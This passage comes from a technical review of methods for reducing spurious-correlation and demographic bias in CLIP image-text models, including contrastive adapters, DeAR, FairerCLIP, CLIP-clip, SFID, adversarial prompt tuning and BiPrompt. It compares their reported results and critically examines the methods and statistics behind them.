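| Ordinary adapter | 60.8 | 36.1 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| Hard sampling only | 56.3 | 84.5 | 58.7 | 58.5 |
| Contrastive loss only | 75.2 | 51.4 | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| Both | 83.7 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |

The gains on CelebA and Waterbirds have different causes. On CelebA, most of the gain comes from repeating the misclassified images, and the contrastive loss adds 5.5 points. On Waterbirds, repetition alone does slightly worse than ordinary training, so the gain depends on the contrastive loss.

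Zhang and Ré also tested a simpler method, deep feature reweighting, which trains a linear classifier on data balanced between groups. In place of the groups, they used correctly and incorrectly classified images. With ResNet-50, the method reached 89.6% accuracy on the worst CelebA group, almost the same as the contrastive adapter's 90.0%, but at most 63.9% on the worst Waterbirds group. A rebalanced linear classifier may therefore be enough for problems like CelebA's.

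On Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, hard sampling caused most of the drop in accuracy. Zero-shot errors on these datasets probably have less to do with a rare group, so repeating the misclassified examples mainly distorts the training data.

Removing the cross-entropy loss also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 83.7% to 60.7% with ResNet-50 and from 80.7% to 23.1% with ViT-B/32, well below zero-shot CLIP's 47.0%. Results without this loss varied widely between runs. The contrastive loss gathers images of one class together but does not place them near the sentence for that class, and the classifier works by comparing images with sentences.

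The number of comparisons mattered less. Larger sets of positives and negatives helped a little, but even one of each per anchor gave a large improvement over zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Training with a hundred images

Zhang and Ré repeated the Waterbirds experiment with small samples that kept the original group proportions. A sample of 100 images contained only one waterbird on land. Contrastive adapting still raised worst-group accuracy to 20.8 points above zero-shot CLIP.

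Spread Spurious Attribute uses a small set of group labels to retrain a whole ResNet-50. The contrastive adapter beat it by 42.6 points with 100 training images and by 25.9 points with 250. On the full dataset, Spread Spurious Attribute did better, reaching 89.0% compared with 86.9% for the best contrastive adapter.

The small-sample comparison does not isolate the adapter's effect, because the two methods started from different models. The rival method used a network trained only on ImageNet, while the adapter used embeddings from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. Much of the adapter's advantage may therefore come from CLIP. The result is still encouraging for someone with few labelled images, although choosing the settings requires group-labelled validation images in addition to the 100 training images.

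### How it compares with results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have improved on contrastive adapting, but by less than their headline figures suggest. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Source | Trained part | Encoder | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | Contrastive adapter | ResNet-50 | 83.7 | 90.0 |
| Zhang and Ré | Contrastive adapter | ViT-L/14 | 86.9 | 84.6 |
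| Zhu and colleagues | Linear classifier | ResNet-50 | 84.3 | 91.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Adapter | ResNet-50 | 78.2 | 91.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Linear classifier | ViT-L/14 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| Mertia and colleagues | Linear map | ViT-L/14, larger images | 82.0 | not reported |

Zhu and colleagues offer the closest comparison, because they used the same frozen CLIP models. Their method trains a linear classifier using guessed group labels. With ResNet-50, this classifier has 4,096 parameters, against 263,424 for the contrastive adapter. Its worst-group accuracy matches or exceeds the adapter's in all four cases, but only the gain of 5.8 points on CelebA with ViT-L/14 looks like more than noise. The other differences are about a point or less. The standard error is about 1.4 points for a score of 84% on the 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set, and over 2 points for blond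 men in CelebA.

When Zhu and colleagues applied their method to an adapter instead, it scored 5.5 points lower than contrastive adapting on Waterbirds and 1.5 points higher on CelebA. On Living-17 with ResNet-50, their linear classifier scored 65.0%, above the contrastive adapter's 62.0% but below the 70.7% that Zhang and Ré had reported for an ordinary adapter.

Their baselines also differ from the earlier ones. For an ordinary adapter with ResNet-50, they report 60.6% accuracy on the worst CelebA group, compared with 36.1% in Zhang and Ré, possibly because their adapter changes the text embeddings as well as the image embeddings. Ordinary training serves this group poorly by either figure.

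The highest recent scores come from training prompts inside the image encoder instead of an adapter, which requires access to the model itself. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.8% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 91.8% on the worst CelebA group, with a ViT-B/16 encoder. The paper's comparison makes the contrastive adapter look stronger than it was, because it lists 86.9% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA as if one model had achieved both, when the first figure is from ViT-L/14 and the second from ResNet-50. For Waterbirds, a fairer comparison is the 83.1% that Zhang and Ré obtained with CLIP ViT-B/16, though the two ViT-B/16 encoders may have had different pretraining.

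The method of Mertia and colleagues is the recent method most similar to contrastive adapting. It trains a single square matrix on the image embeddings, starting from the identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged. It selects pairs of images by similarity alone, without using wrong predictions. Training pushes apart very similar images of different classes and pulls together dissimilar images of the same class, and stops moving a pair once it passes a set margin.

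On Waterbirds, this method scores lower than the contrastive adapter did four years earlier, a comparison that Mertia and colleagues do not make. Its advantage is on UrbanCars, where two attributes are misleading at once. It scored 81.2% on the worst group there, against 38.7% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same embeddings. In a test of the two forces, pushing alone gave 48.4%, pulling alone gave 6.5%, and both together gave 83.9%.

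## Training a module to remove gender, age or race from embeddings

Contrastive adapting needs a correct class for every training image, so it offers little help with neutral searches such as "a smart person". Several methods instead try to remove the attribute from the embeddings. If portrait embeddings contained no trace of gender, a search could not favour men or women. An embedding of all zeros would hide gender, but the corrected embedding also has to stay close to the sentences that describe the picture. These methods therefore train the module to hide the attribute while limiting the damage to the match between image and text.

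### DeAR: subtracting a learned vector

Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR* (short for "debiasing with additive residuals"), assume that an image embedding u is the sum of two vectors. One carries gender, race and age, and the other carries everything else. A trained matrix R estimates the first vector, and subtracting it should leave the second:

ū = u − Ru

To support this assumption, they fitted a linear regression to 10,000 random pairs of photographs, each with one woman and one man. The regression used the difference between the two image embeddings to predict the difference between the text embeddings of "photo of a woman" and "photo of a man", with almost no error. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the target is the same vector for every pair, so a regression with a constant term could fit it perfectly while ignoring the images.

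Training has two stages. Seth and colleagues first train a classifier on 86,700 FairFace images to predict race, age group and gender from CLIP's embeddings. They then freeze it and train R to lower

L = ‖u − ū‖ + Σₐ max_c pₐ(c) − 0.0001 · Σₐ CEₐ

Here a runs over the three attributes, pₐ(c) is the probability that the classifier gives to label c, and CEₐ is its cross-entropy loss.

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which limits how far the embedding moves. The last term rewards wrong answers from the classifier, but a wrong answer can still reveal the attribute. If the classifier is 99% sure of the wrong gender, CE is 4.6, yet reversing the answer gives the right gender. Seth and colleagues saw such flips when they used this term alone. The middle term discourages flips because it is 0.99 for a confident answer and 0.5 for an even split between two genders. With the published weights,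 it outweighs the last term, since moving from an even split to a confident wrong answer improves the last term by 0.0004 and worsens the middle one by 0.49.

Freezing the classifier seems to matter. When Seth and colleagues trained it together with R, training did not converge, and some kinds of bias became worse than in unmodified CLIP.

They tested the finished module on FairFace with flattering and unflattering captions. These are the MaxSkew values for the top 1,000 results:

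| Attribute | Positive captions, CLIP | Positive captions, DeAR | Negative captions, CLIP | Negative captions, DeAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Race | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Age | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

All six values fell, although the changes were much smaller on a second dataset of people in everyday scenes. For race and negative captions, the log ratio for the most under-represented group went from −5.12 to −6.28, so that group became even rarer in the results, a change that MaxSkew does not measure. On ALBEF, another image-text model, the correction overshot and turned a preference for young people into a preference for old people, which Seth and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate age classifier.

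The falling MaxSkew values do not show that the attribute is gone. R was trained against one particular classifier, and a new classifier trained on the corrected embeddings might still predict the attribute. One reason to expect this is that when the image encoder ends without an activation function, as CLIP's does, the whole correction multiplies u by the matrix I − R. Unless that matrix maps some direction to zero, one can invert it and recover the original embedding, including its gender information. Seth and colleagues' evidence for removal is mostly visual, such as two-dimensional plots in which the groups overlap more after the correction. Training a new classifier would be a stricter test.

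### FairerCLIP: measuring dependence with a formula

Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, replace the classifier with a direct measure of statistical dependence, a simplified form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion:

Dep(Z, S) = Σⱼ Σ_β Cov²(Zⱼ, β(S))

Z is the corrected embedding with entries Zⱼ, S is the attribute, and β runs over a set of functions of S. The covariance is far from zero when an entry tends to be higher for one group than for another. Because the formula squares the covariance, reversing the groups leaves Dep unchanged, so the flips that were a problem in DeAR give no advantage here.

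Each entry of Z is a nonlinear function of the original embedding:

Zⱼ = Σᵢ θⱼᵢ k(uᵢ, u)

The uᵢ are the training embeddings, and k is a kernel, a function that is close to 1 when two embeddings are similar and close to 0 when they are far apart. Training consists of choosing the weights θ. The method does this for images and for text, to maximise

Dep(Z_I, Y) − τ_I Dep(Z_I, S) + Dep(Z_T, Y) − τ_T Dep(Z_T, S) + τ_z Dep(Z_I, Z_T)

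where Y is the class, and I and T stand for image and text. The terms with Y preserve information about the class, the terms with S remove the attribute, and the last term keeps images and sentences related to each other. The τ values set the balance. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take the class and attribute labels, or use CLIP's zero-shot guesses where labels are missing.
2. Hold the text weights fixed and solve for the image weights. With one side fixed, the problem has an exact solution, which consists of the leading eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the training data.
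3. Hold the image weights fixed and solve for the text weights in the same way.
4. If the class labels were guesses, guess them again from the new embeddings, then return to step 2. Keep the original guesses for the attribute, because the corrected embeddings contain less and less information about it.

Exact solutions make training fast. Dehdashtian and colleagues report that training took 32 seconds on Waterbirds and 222 seconds on CelebA, while the contrastive adapter took 1,202 and 20,602 seconds on the same machine.

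FairerCLIP's most striking result was in predicting high cheekbones in CelebA, an attribute that differs in frequency between men and women. With ViT-L/14, the equal-opportunity gap between the genders was 14 points for a linear probe and 6.3 for the contrastive adapter. FairerCLIP's gap was 0.005 points, at a similar average accuracy of about 84%. Without the terms that remove gender information, its gap was 6.4 points, so the low figure clearly depends on them. The exact value is partly luck, because even with 10,000 test faces of each gender, the standard error of such a gap would be about half a point. On FairFace, FairerCLIP lowered MaxSkew with ViT-B/32 from 0.206 to 0.097 for gender and from 0.743 to 0.408 for race.

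For an attribute with two values, Dep is zero whenever each entry of the embedding has the same average in both groups, because every covariance in the formula above is then zero. This condition is weaker than independence, which limits what these results show, although Dehdashtian and colleagues state that Dep is zero only when the embedding is independent of the attribute. If an entry were 0 for every woman and either 1 or −1, equally often, for men, it would add nothing to Dep but would still reveal everyone's gender.

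The other limit is the size of the output. Dehdashtian and colleagues set the number of entries in Z to one less than the number of classes, so a task with two classes reduces each embedding to a single number. A single number may be enough to separate blond from other hair, but it is no longer a general-purpose embedding that can be searched with new queries. It also makes the FairFace scores hard to interpret, because the cosine similarity of two single numbers can only be 1 or −1, so the order of the search results must come from something else.

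### Correcting images and text together

A simpler family of methods uses attribute labels to find the entries of the embedding that carry the attribute. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2021) introduced CLIP-clip, which ranks the entries of the image embedding by their mutual information with gender, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and deletes the top 100 or so from both image and text embeddings. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (Jung, Jang and Wang, 2024) introduced Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID), which trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the attribute. SFID then takes the 50 entries the forest relies on most and replaces each with its average over the images where the forest was least confident.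 Unlike deletion, this keeps the embedding at its full length, which matters when another model takes it as input.

Zhang and colleagues object that CLIP-clip deletes the same entries from both embeddings, as if images and text had the same biases. To compare the biases, they ran six association tests on each encoder, using variants of the WEAT score described earlier. The image encoder linked men with careers and women with family. The text encoder's significant biases concerned race and science versus the liberal arts. The gender-science association was large in text, but in images it was small, not significant and opposite in sign.

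The tests support the general point only weakly. *Supplementary Materials for Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli) uses a significance threshold of p < 0.1, so twelve tests would produce about one false positive on average. The text result for gender and science also links women with science, which is the opposite of the stereotype. Berg and colleagues reversed the sign of such scores by slightly rewording a query, so some of the mismatch may come from the choice of sentences. It would still be surprising if two separately built encoders stored a bias in exactly the same entries.

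The method that Zhang and colleagues propose trains a small module to estimate a bias vector for each embedding, and then subtracts it on both sides:

corrected text = f(t) − B(f(t))

corrected image = g(v) − B(g(v))

Here f and g are CLIP's frozen text and image encoders, and B is the module, which consists of two networks with one hidden layer each. The module is trained with two losses.

The bias-alignment loss makes the bias vectors of a matching image and sentence carry similar information. Requiring the two vectors to be equal could destroy other content, so the procedure compares them indirectly, through a queue of recent image-text pairs. It computes the similarity of the text's bias vector to every text in the queue, and of the image's bias vector to every image. A softmax turns each list of similarities into probabilities, p_t for the text and p_v for the image, and the loss is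 the KL-divergence of p_t from p_v. Suppose the queue holds pairs for two men and two women, and the text's bias vector gives probabilities of 0.4 for each man and 0.1 for each woman. If the image's bias vector gives 0.25 for each person, the loss is 0.19. The loss is 0 if the image's bias vector gives the same probabilities as the text's.

The counterfactual loss uses pairs of sentences that differ in one attribute. For a FairFace portrait, the procedure writes a sentence from the labels, such as "This is a photo of a middle-aged white male", and a copy with "female" in place of "male". The target is the set of similarities between the true sentence's unmodified embedding and the images in the queue. At each step the procedure picks one of the two sentences at random, corrects its embedding, and penalises any difference between its similarities and the target, so both sentences are trained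 towards the same target. The target similarities are higher for images of men when the portrait shows a man, and higher for images of women when it shows a woman. Over many portraits these differences should roughly cancel, leaving the two corrected sentences close together.

The loss for images is similar but uses no swapped copies. Zhang and colleagues decided against generating a female version of each man's photograph because doing so would take a lot of computation and could produce unfaithful pictures.

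They then removed each loss in turn. The table gives MaxSkew on FairFace with ViT-B/16, after training on FairFace:

| Attribute | Unmodified CLIP | Both losses | Without counterfactual loss | Without alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.218 | 0.080 | 0.167 | 0.095 |
| Age | 0.657 | 0.608 | 0.642 | 0.691 |
| Race | 0.528 | 0.353 | 0.540 | 0.492 |

The counterfactual loss accounts for most of the reduction in gender bias. When the target is an equal split, a MaxSkew of 0.218 means that about 62% of the results come from one gender. Training with both losses lowers that share to 54%, compared with 55% for the counterfactual loss alone and 59% for the alignment loss alone. Adding the alignment loss, which motivated the method, therefore lowers the share by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. The alignment loss looks more useful for age and race. Without it,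 age bias ends up higher than in unmodified CLIP, and race bias falls by only a fifth as much as it does with both losses.

The gains for age are small even when a module is trained on age alone, and they nearly vanish when one module removes all three attributes. Age MaxSkew is 0.608 with the age-only module and 0.649 with the combined one.

### What a hidden attribute does not guarantee

Hiding gender does not make a classifier equally accurate for men and women, and it can make equal accuracy impossible when a class is more common in one group. If predictions of blond hair carry no information about gender, the classifier labels the same share of men and women blond, say 13%. In the CelebA training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the classifier must miss at least 11 of every 24 blond women and label at least 11 of every 98 non-blond men blond. It could equalise the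 miss rates only by missing nearly half of the blond men too, and it would still wrongly label far more men than women blond.

Measurements with FACET's occupation labels also show little benefit. Jung and colleagues report an average recall gap of 11.6 points between men and women for CLIP ViT-B/32. DeAR reduced it to 10.4, CLIP-clip to 10.8 and SFID to 10.2, with uncertainties of 0.7 to 0.9 points. Lian and colleagues found no reduction with ViT-L/14. The gap was 8.9 points before correction, 9.3 with SFID and 9.2 with FairerCLIP. These modules usually learn from cropped faces, whereas FACET shows whole bodies, and this difference may explain part of the failure.

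A module that hides gender makes it harder to answer queries that legitimately specify a gender. Wang and colleagues point out that an unbiased search for such a query should leave out people of the other gender. But in the joint method, the counterfactual loss is lowest when "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" have the same corrected embedding, and a search would then return the same pictures for both.

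DeAR raised CLIP's error rate on the class "man" in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, from 45% to 71%. Seth and colleagues read this as proof that the debiasing works. The increase does suggest that the module removes gender information, but a user searching for men would see it as a fault.

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) measured how debiasing affects searches that name a gender, using a method that adjusts CLIP for each query. On FACET, 69% of unmodified CLIP's top ten results for these queries matched the named gender. When the method optimised only for balance, the share fell to 53%, hardly better than chance. Adding a reward for agreement with the original CLIP prevented most of this loss.

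Image generators that use corrected embeddings give mixed results. Jung and colleagues asked generators for pictures of a man or a woman in each of 83 professions. DeAR raised the share of SDXL's pictures that showed the wrong gender from 2% to 45%, because nearly all of them showed the same gender. It made almost no difference with another generator, CoDi. SFID lowered SDXL's error rate to 1%, but Lian and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on such prompts from 75% to 67% with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They counted errors only on the five prompts where the pictures matched the text worst, which probably explains why even the unmodified generator was only 75% accurate.

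Jung and colleagues also offer a version of SFID for prompts that name a gender. It overwrites the 50 entries with values typical of that gender instead of ambiguous ones. With this version, SDXL's error rate was again about 1%, but the system must first detect which prompts name a gender.

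## Tuning prompts to reduce group bias

The modules described so far change an embedding after the encoder produces it. Prompt tuning adds a few trained vectors to the query before the text encoder processes it and leaves the image embeddings unchanged. Berg and colleagues used it in 2022 to make face search results more even across groups, but their experiments also show that this training can easily go wrong.

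### How learned vectors enter the text encoder

CLIP's text encoder splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 49,152. It looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each token, adds markers for the start and end, and passes the sequence through a transformer with 12 layers. Multiplying the output at the end marker by one more matrix gives the sentence's embedding.

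Someone who rewords a query can only choose among the vectors in the lookup table. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, removed this restriction with a method named Context Optimization (CoOp). Its input for a class is

[v₁] [v₂] … [v_M] [class name]

where each v is a vector of 512 numbers that training can set freely. The class name keeps its normal vectors, and all classes usually share the same v's. Zhou and colleagues mostly used 16 of them, or 8,192 trained numbers. With two vectors, Berg and colleagues trained only 1,024.

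Backpropagation computes how a small change in each learned vector v would affect the loss. It works backwards from the loss through the whole text encoder, one layer at a time. If a layer computes y = Wx and the gradient of the loss with respect to y is g, then the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg. This calculation uses the frozen matrix W but does not change it. At the input, every position in the sequence has a gradient, but training updates only the learned vectors.

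Tuning a text prompt leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so it can counteract their bias but cannot remove it. Let d be the average embedding of men's portraits minus the average embedding of women's. If all embeddings have length 1, men's average similarity to a query embedding t exceeds women's by d·t. Tuning the prompt can bring this difference to zero by making t perpendicular to d.

This limit matters because much of CLIP's gender bias seems to come from the image encoder. In one test in *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), debiasing only that encoder reduced the gap between genders to 0–0.03, depending on the training method. Debiasing the whole model did no better, with gaps of 0–0.05. A debiased text prompt also would not help when a user searches with a photograph instead of text.

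### The cost compared with an adapter

A prompt has far fewer trained parameters than an adapter but can need more memory to train. *Multi-Modal Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning via Graph Neural Network* (2024) lists about 8,000 trained parameters for CoOp and 524,000 for CLIP-Adapter, a widely used adapter, but CoOp needed about twice as much memory in training (18.9 against 9.3, apparently in gigabytes). Xiao and colleagues note that training a prompt still requires storing the frozen network's intermediate results, which usually take up the most memory.

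The published training times conflict. *Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that CoOp took 7.5 hours on ImageNet with 16 images per class, while an adapter took 4.8 minutes and was more accurate (65.5% against 63.0%). Much of the time difference comes from running CoOp for 200 passes through the data and the adapter for 20, though CoOp was also about nine times slower per pass. Zhou and colleagues themselves used 50 passes on ImageNet, which would take just under two hours at the same speed.

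*Tip-Adapter* (2022) explains that CoOp has to run the text encoder at every training step because its prompt keeps changing, whereas an adapter can reuse stored sentence embeddings. But *HeGraphAdapter* (2024) reports almost equal times per pass on ImageNet, 41 seconds for CoOp and 46 for CLIP-Adapter, possibly because both programs also ran the image encoder on every picture, which would take long enough to hide the difference. Storing the image embeddings in advance avoids this repeated computation for both methods.

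ImageNet is also a poor fit for prompt tuning, because each training step involves up to 1,000 class sentences. Waterbirds needs two, and a typical debiasing run needs about ten queries. Berg and colleagues report that a run takes about three hours on one GPU. After training, the prompt adds almost no compute to a search, since each query still needs only one pass through the text encoder.

### Training against a gender classifier

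The method of Berg and colleagues needs face images with gender labels, but no correct answers to the queries. It trains the prompt against an adversary, a small classifier that tries to guess a person's gender from CLIP's similarity scores:

1. Write ten neutral queries of the form "A photo of a … person", using the adjectives good, evil, smart, dumb, attractive, unattractive, lawful, criminal, friendly and unfriendly. The researchers left out pairs such as happy and sad, which a facial expression can show, and beautiful and handsome, which are linked to gender.
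2. Put the two trainable vectors in front of each query and compute its similarity to each face in a batch from FairFace. Every face now has ten scores.
3. Give the ten scores to the adversary, a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Train it to predict the gender label, with the prompt held fixed. The adversary trains alone for the first two passes through the data.
4. Hold the adversary fixed and change the two vectors to raise its cross-entropy loss. If men tend to score higher on "smart" and lower on "friendly", the adversary can use that pattern, and this step weakens it.
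5. Alternate between steps 3 and 4, with ten batches for each.

With equal numbers of men and women, an adversary that can only guess has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. A prompt could push the loss above this by reversing the pattern the adversary relies on. DeAR needed an extra loss term to prevent this. Here the adversary keeps training, so it can soon learn to use the reversed pattern too.

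The full method adds the image-text contrastive loss from CLIP's own training, computed on photographs and captions from a collection named Flickr30k. If L_adv is the adversary's cross-entropy and L_itc the image-text loss, training changes the prompt to lower

λ L_itc − L_adv, with λ = 0.05

### Why equal scores are not enough

The adversarial part has the trivial solution mentioned earlier, in which every image gets the same score. To avoid it, Berg and colleagues limited training to two vectors and added the image-text loss. They also tried the adversarial loss alone on larger parts of the model. The table shows gender MaxSkew for the first 1,000 results on FairFace, and accuracy on CIFAR-100:

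| Trained part | MaxSkew | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified CLIP) | 0.233 | 66.5% |
| Two prompt vectors | 0.073 | 54.3% |
| Final projection | 0.642 | 40.6% |
| Text encoder layers | 0.691 | 43.4% |
| Layers of both encoders | 0.688 | 6.6% |

In the last two rows, MaxSkew is close to ln 2, its maximum for two equal groups. This means that nearly all the results within a search had the same gender, even though the training was meant to hide gender.

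A likely explanation is that the scores became nearly equal but not identical. Suppose every man's portrait scores 0.2501 on "smart" and every woman's scores 0.2500. The adversary could barely use such a small difference to predict gender, but a search uses only the order of the scores, so it would return all the men first. A low similarity between the adversary's predictions and the labels therefore doesn't prove that the results are balanced, and the ranking needs to be tested separately.

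The failure also fits Seth and colleagues' finding that training did not converge when they updated the classifier and the correction together. Adversarial training seems hard to control when it can change many parameters. Training only two vectors apparently leaves too little freedom for the same collapse, though accuracy still fell by a large amount.

### What each loss contributes

Berg and colleagues tested the two losses separately and together, using CLIP ViT-B/16. Flickr retrieval is the share of captions whose correct photograph is among the first five results. The second column converts MaxSkew into the share of results from the over-represented gender, assuming the collection has equal numbers of men and women.

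| Prompt training | MaxSkew | Larger gender's share | NDKL | Flickr retrieval | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 63% | 0.104 | 85.9% | 68.1% |
| Adversarial loss only | 0.073 | 54% | 0.021 | 64.2% | 54.9% |
| Image-text loss only | 0.247 | 64% | 0.104 | 90.6% | 68.4% |
| Both losses | 0.113 | 56% | 0.036 | 88.5% | 67.6% |

Adversarial training alone cut MaxSkew by 69% but reduced Flickr retrieval by 25% and ImageNet accuracy by 19%. Training with both losses cut MaxSkew by 52% and raised Flickr retrieval by 3%. For a query that favours men, the 52% cut lowers the share of men among the top results from about 63% to 56%, which looks like a smaller improvement than 52%.

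The rise in Flickr retrieval is weak evidence that the model kept its general ability, because the image-text loss used training pictures from Flickr30k, the same collection as the test pictures. The image-text loss alone raised retrieval to 90.6%, so the prompt evidently learned something about Flickr's photographs or captions. Adding the adversarial loss lowered that figure by about two points.

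ImageNet is a better check because the prompt was not trained on its pictures or class names. With both losses, accuracy there fell only from 68.1% to 67.6%. This supports the claim that the image-text loss prevents most of the damage, at least on one broad test of recognition. However, the weight λ has to be large enough, since at 0.0001 or below, ImageNet accuracy dropped to about 55%, almost the same as with no image-text loss.

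Much of the damage comes from the extra vectors themselves. When Berg and colleagues put two untrained vectors in front of each query, Flickr retrieval fell from 85.9% to 70.1% and CIFAR-100 accuracy from 66.5% to 59.4%, even though they started from CLIP's padding vector to disturb the query as little as possible. Adversarial training lowered the two scores by a further 6 and 5 points, so they probably go too far in blaming the vectors rather than the training for the loss of performance. But the damage from the vectors does explain why the image-text loss helps so much, because, unlike the adversarial loss, it penalizes the disturbance.

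CLIP-clip, a simpler method, came close to the adversarially trained prompt by deleting 22 of the 512 embedding entries. It reached a MaxSkew of 0.122 and an ImageNet accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 0.113 and 67.6% for the prompt. The prompt had a clear lead only in Flickr retrieval (88.5% against 82.6%), where training on Flickr gave it an advantage. These results give little reason to prefer adversarial training if deleting a few entries is an option.

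The bias scores average over 33 adjectives, including the ten used in training, so they don't show how well the prompt works on new adjectives alone. The test faces were new but came from the same dataset as the training faces. On a second face dataset, the prompt reduced bias less.

Berg and colleagues also checked for a more harmful error, in which CLIP labels a face with a crime-related term such as "thief" instead of the person's ethnicity and gender. A prompt trained only on gender labels reduced this error from 26.9% to 14.9% for white people and from 8.8% to 4.5% for Middle Eastern people. This is encouraging, although "criminal" was one of the training adjectives. For Black and white people, the rate of labels such as "animal" or "gorilla" rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. Such errors are serious enough to test for separately, even at these low rates.

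### Newer methods and BiPrompt

Most prompt-based debiasing since then has aimed to reduce differences in accuracy between groups, such as those on Waterbirds. CoOp's ordinary training lowers the average loss, and errors on a small group have little effect on it, as with an ordinary adapter. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) showed that CoOp can also overfit the training classes. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) gives more weight to misclassified groups, which it identifies without group labels. Yang and colleagues train prompts on generated text instead of images. Zhao and colleagues put prompts inside the image encoder, where the prompts can change the image embeddings directly.

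Gupta, Das and Sethi (2026), in *BiPrompt*, proposed a method that has no separate training stage. It adapts the model to each test image, without group labels, in four steps:

1. Use Grad-CAM to estimate which parts of the image matter to the prediction. Multiply the image by this map to get a foreground view, and by one minus the map to get a background view.
2. Move the sentence embedding f_c of each class towards the average f̄ of all the class embeddings:

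   f̂_c = α f_c + (1 − α) f̄

3. Take one or a few gradient steps on α and a few other values. The aim is to make the prediction for the foreground view match the prediction for the whole image, and to make the prediction for the background view differ from it.
4. Classify the image with the adjusted sentence embeddings.

BiPrompt's trained values act on finished sentence embeddings, so despite its name, the method as described is closer to a very small text adapter than to the prompt tuning explained above.

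The published equations leave some doubt about how the method works. The loss for the two views is

KL(p_foreground ‖ p_image) − β cos(p_background, p_image)

where each p is a list of class probabilities. Lowering this loss raises the cosine, which makes the background prediction more similar to the whole image's prediction, the opposite of the stated aim. The minus sign is probably a misprint. The full loss also includes a cross-entropy term, which needs a class label, and Gupta and colleagues do not explain which label they use for a test image.

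Step 2 raises a further problem, because it can't change any prediction when there are only two classes. In that case

f̂₁ − f̂₂ = α (f₁ − f₂)

If the original embeddings have length 1, the two new ones have equal length, so for any positive α the predicted class stays the same and only the margin changes. All three datasets in the main test of group accuracy have two classes, so the gains there must come from the other adjusted values, which Gupta and colleagues call "normalization weights" without defining them, or from the treatment of the background.

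The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. CamelDeer and SpiderCrab are datasets of animal pictures with misleading backgrounds. SEraser is an earlier method that adapts a prompt to each test image so that the model no longer makes a confident prediction from the background alone. BLIP-2 is another image-text model.

| Dataset and model | Unmodified | Background masked | SEraser | BiPrompt |
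|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 40.0 | 51.5 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| CamelDeer, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 66.4 | 87.2 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| SpiderCrab, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 42.0 | 90.4 | 94.7 | 95.4 |
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 32.9 | 40.8 | 58.9 | 60.1 |
| Waterbirds, BLIP-2 | 28.2 | 35.1 | 34.7 | 35.5 |

On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, BiPrompt raised worst-group accuracy by almost 27 points over unmodified CLIP and average accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9%. But it beat SEraser by only 0.7 to 1.3 points in every row. The standard error of a score near 66% on the worst Waterbirds group is almost 2 points, so the lead there could be due to chance. On CamelDeer and SpiderCrab, masking the background accounts for most of the gain. For these tests, Gupta and colleagues located the background with SAM, a separate model that outlines objects, so the results also depend on that model. They did not test the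 two halves of BiPrompt separately.

With BLIP-2, the worst group gained 7 points while average accuracy fell slightly, from 57.7% to 56.3%.

BiPrompt's main advantage is that it needs no labelled training set. When labels are available, training still gives much better results. Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter reached 80.7% on the worst Waterbirds group with ViT-B/32, compared with 66.6% for BiPrompt. BiPrompt also slows every prediction because each image needs three passes through the image encoder instead of one, plus the Grad-CAM map and the gradient steps.

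## Working with few or no group labels

Several methods promise the gains of training without group labels, but most of them still use some. Labels can enter a debiasing project at three points:

1. In training, they show which images belong to rare groups, so that training can give these images more weight.
2. In choosing settings, such as the learning rate and the point at which to stop, they allow a comparison of candidate models by worst-group accuracy on validation images.
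3. In the final test, they make it possible to compute worst-group accuracy at all.

"No group labels" often refers only to training. Zhang and Ré, for example, trained contrastive adapting without group labels but chose its settings using validation images that had them. The validation labels may matter more than the missing training labels. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that group information matters most when choosing a model and less during training.

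### What labels cost

Labelling a single attribute across CelebA's 162,770 training images would take almost half a million judgements if three people judged each image, as in FairFace. Validation sets are usually much smaller, so labelling only those takes far less work. Labelling race or gender also creates sensitive data about identifiable people, and annotators can disagree about the categories. Generated text comes already labelled, which avoids some of these problems, but its labels don't describe real validation images.

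Someone also has to know which attribute to label. A team that has not noticed the link between birds and backgrounds would not think to label the backgrounds.

Rare groups are also hard to sample and measure. Only 56 of the Waterbirds training images, or one in 86, show waterbirds on land, so a random sample of 1,000 images would contain about 12 of them. If a team set aside half of the 56 for validation, each image would change the group's measured accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

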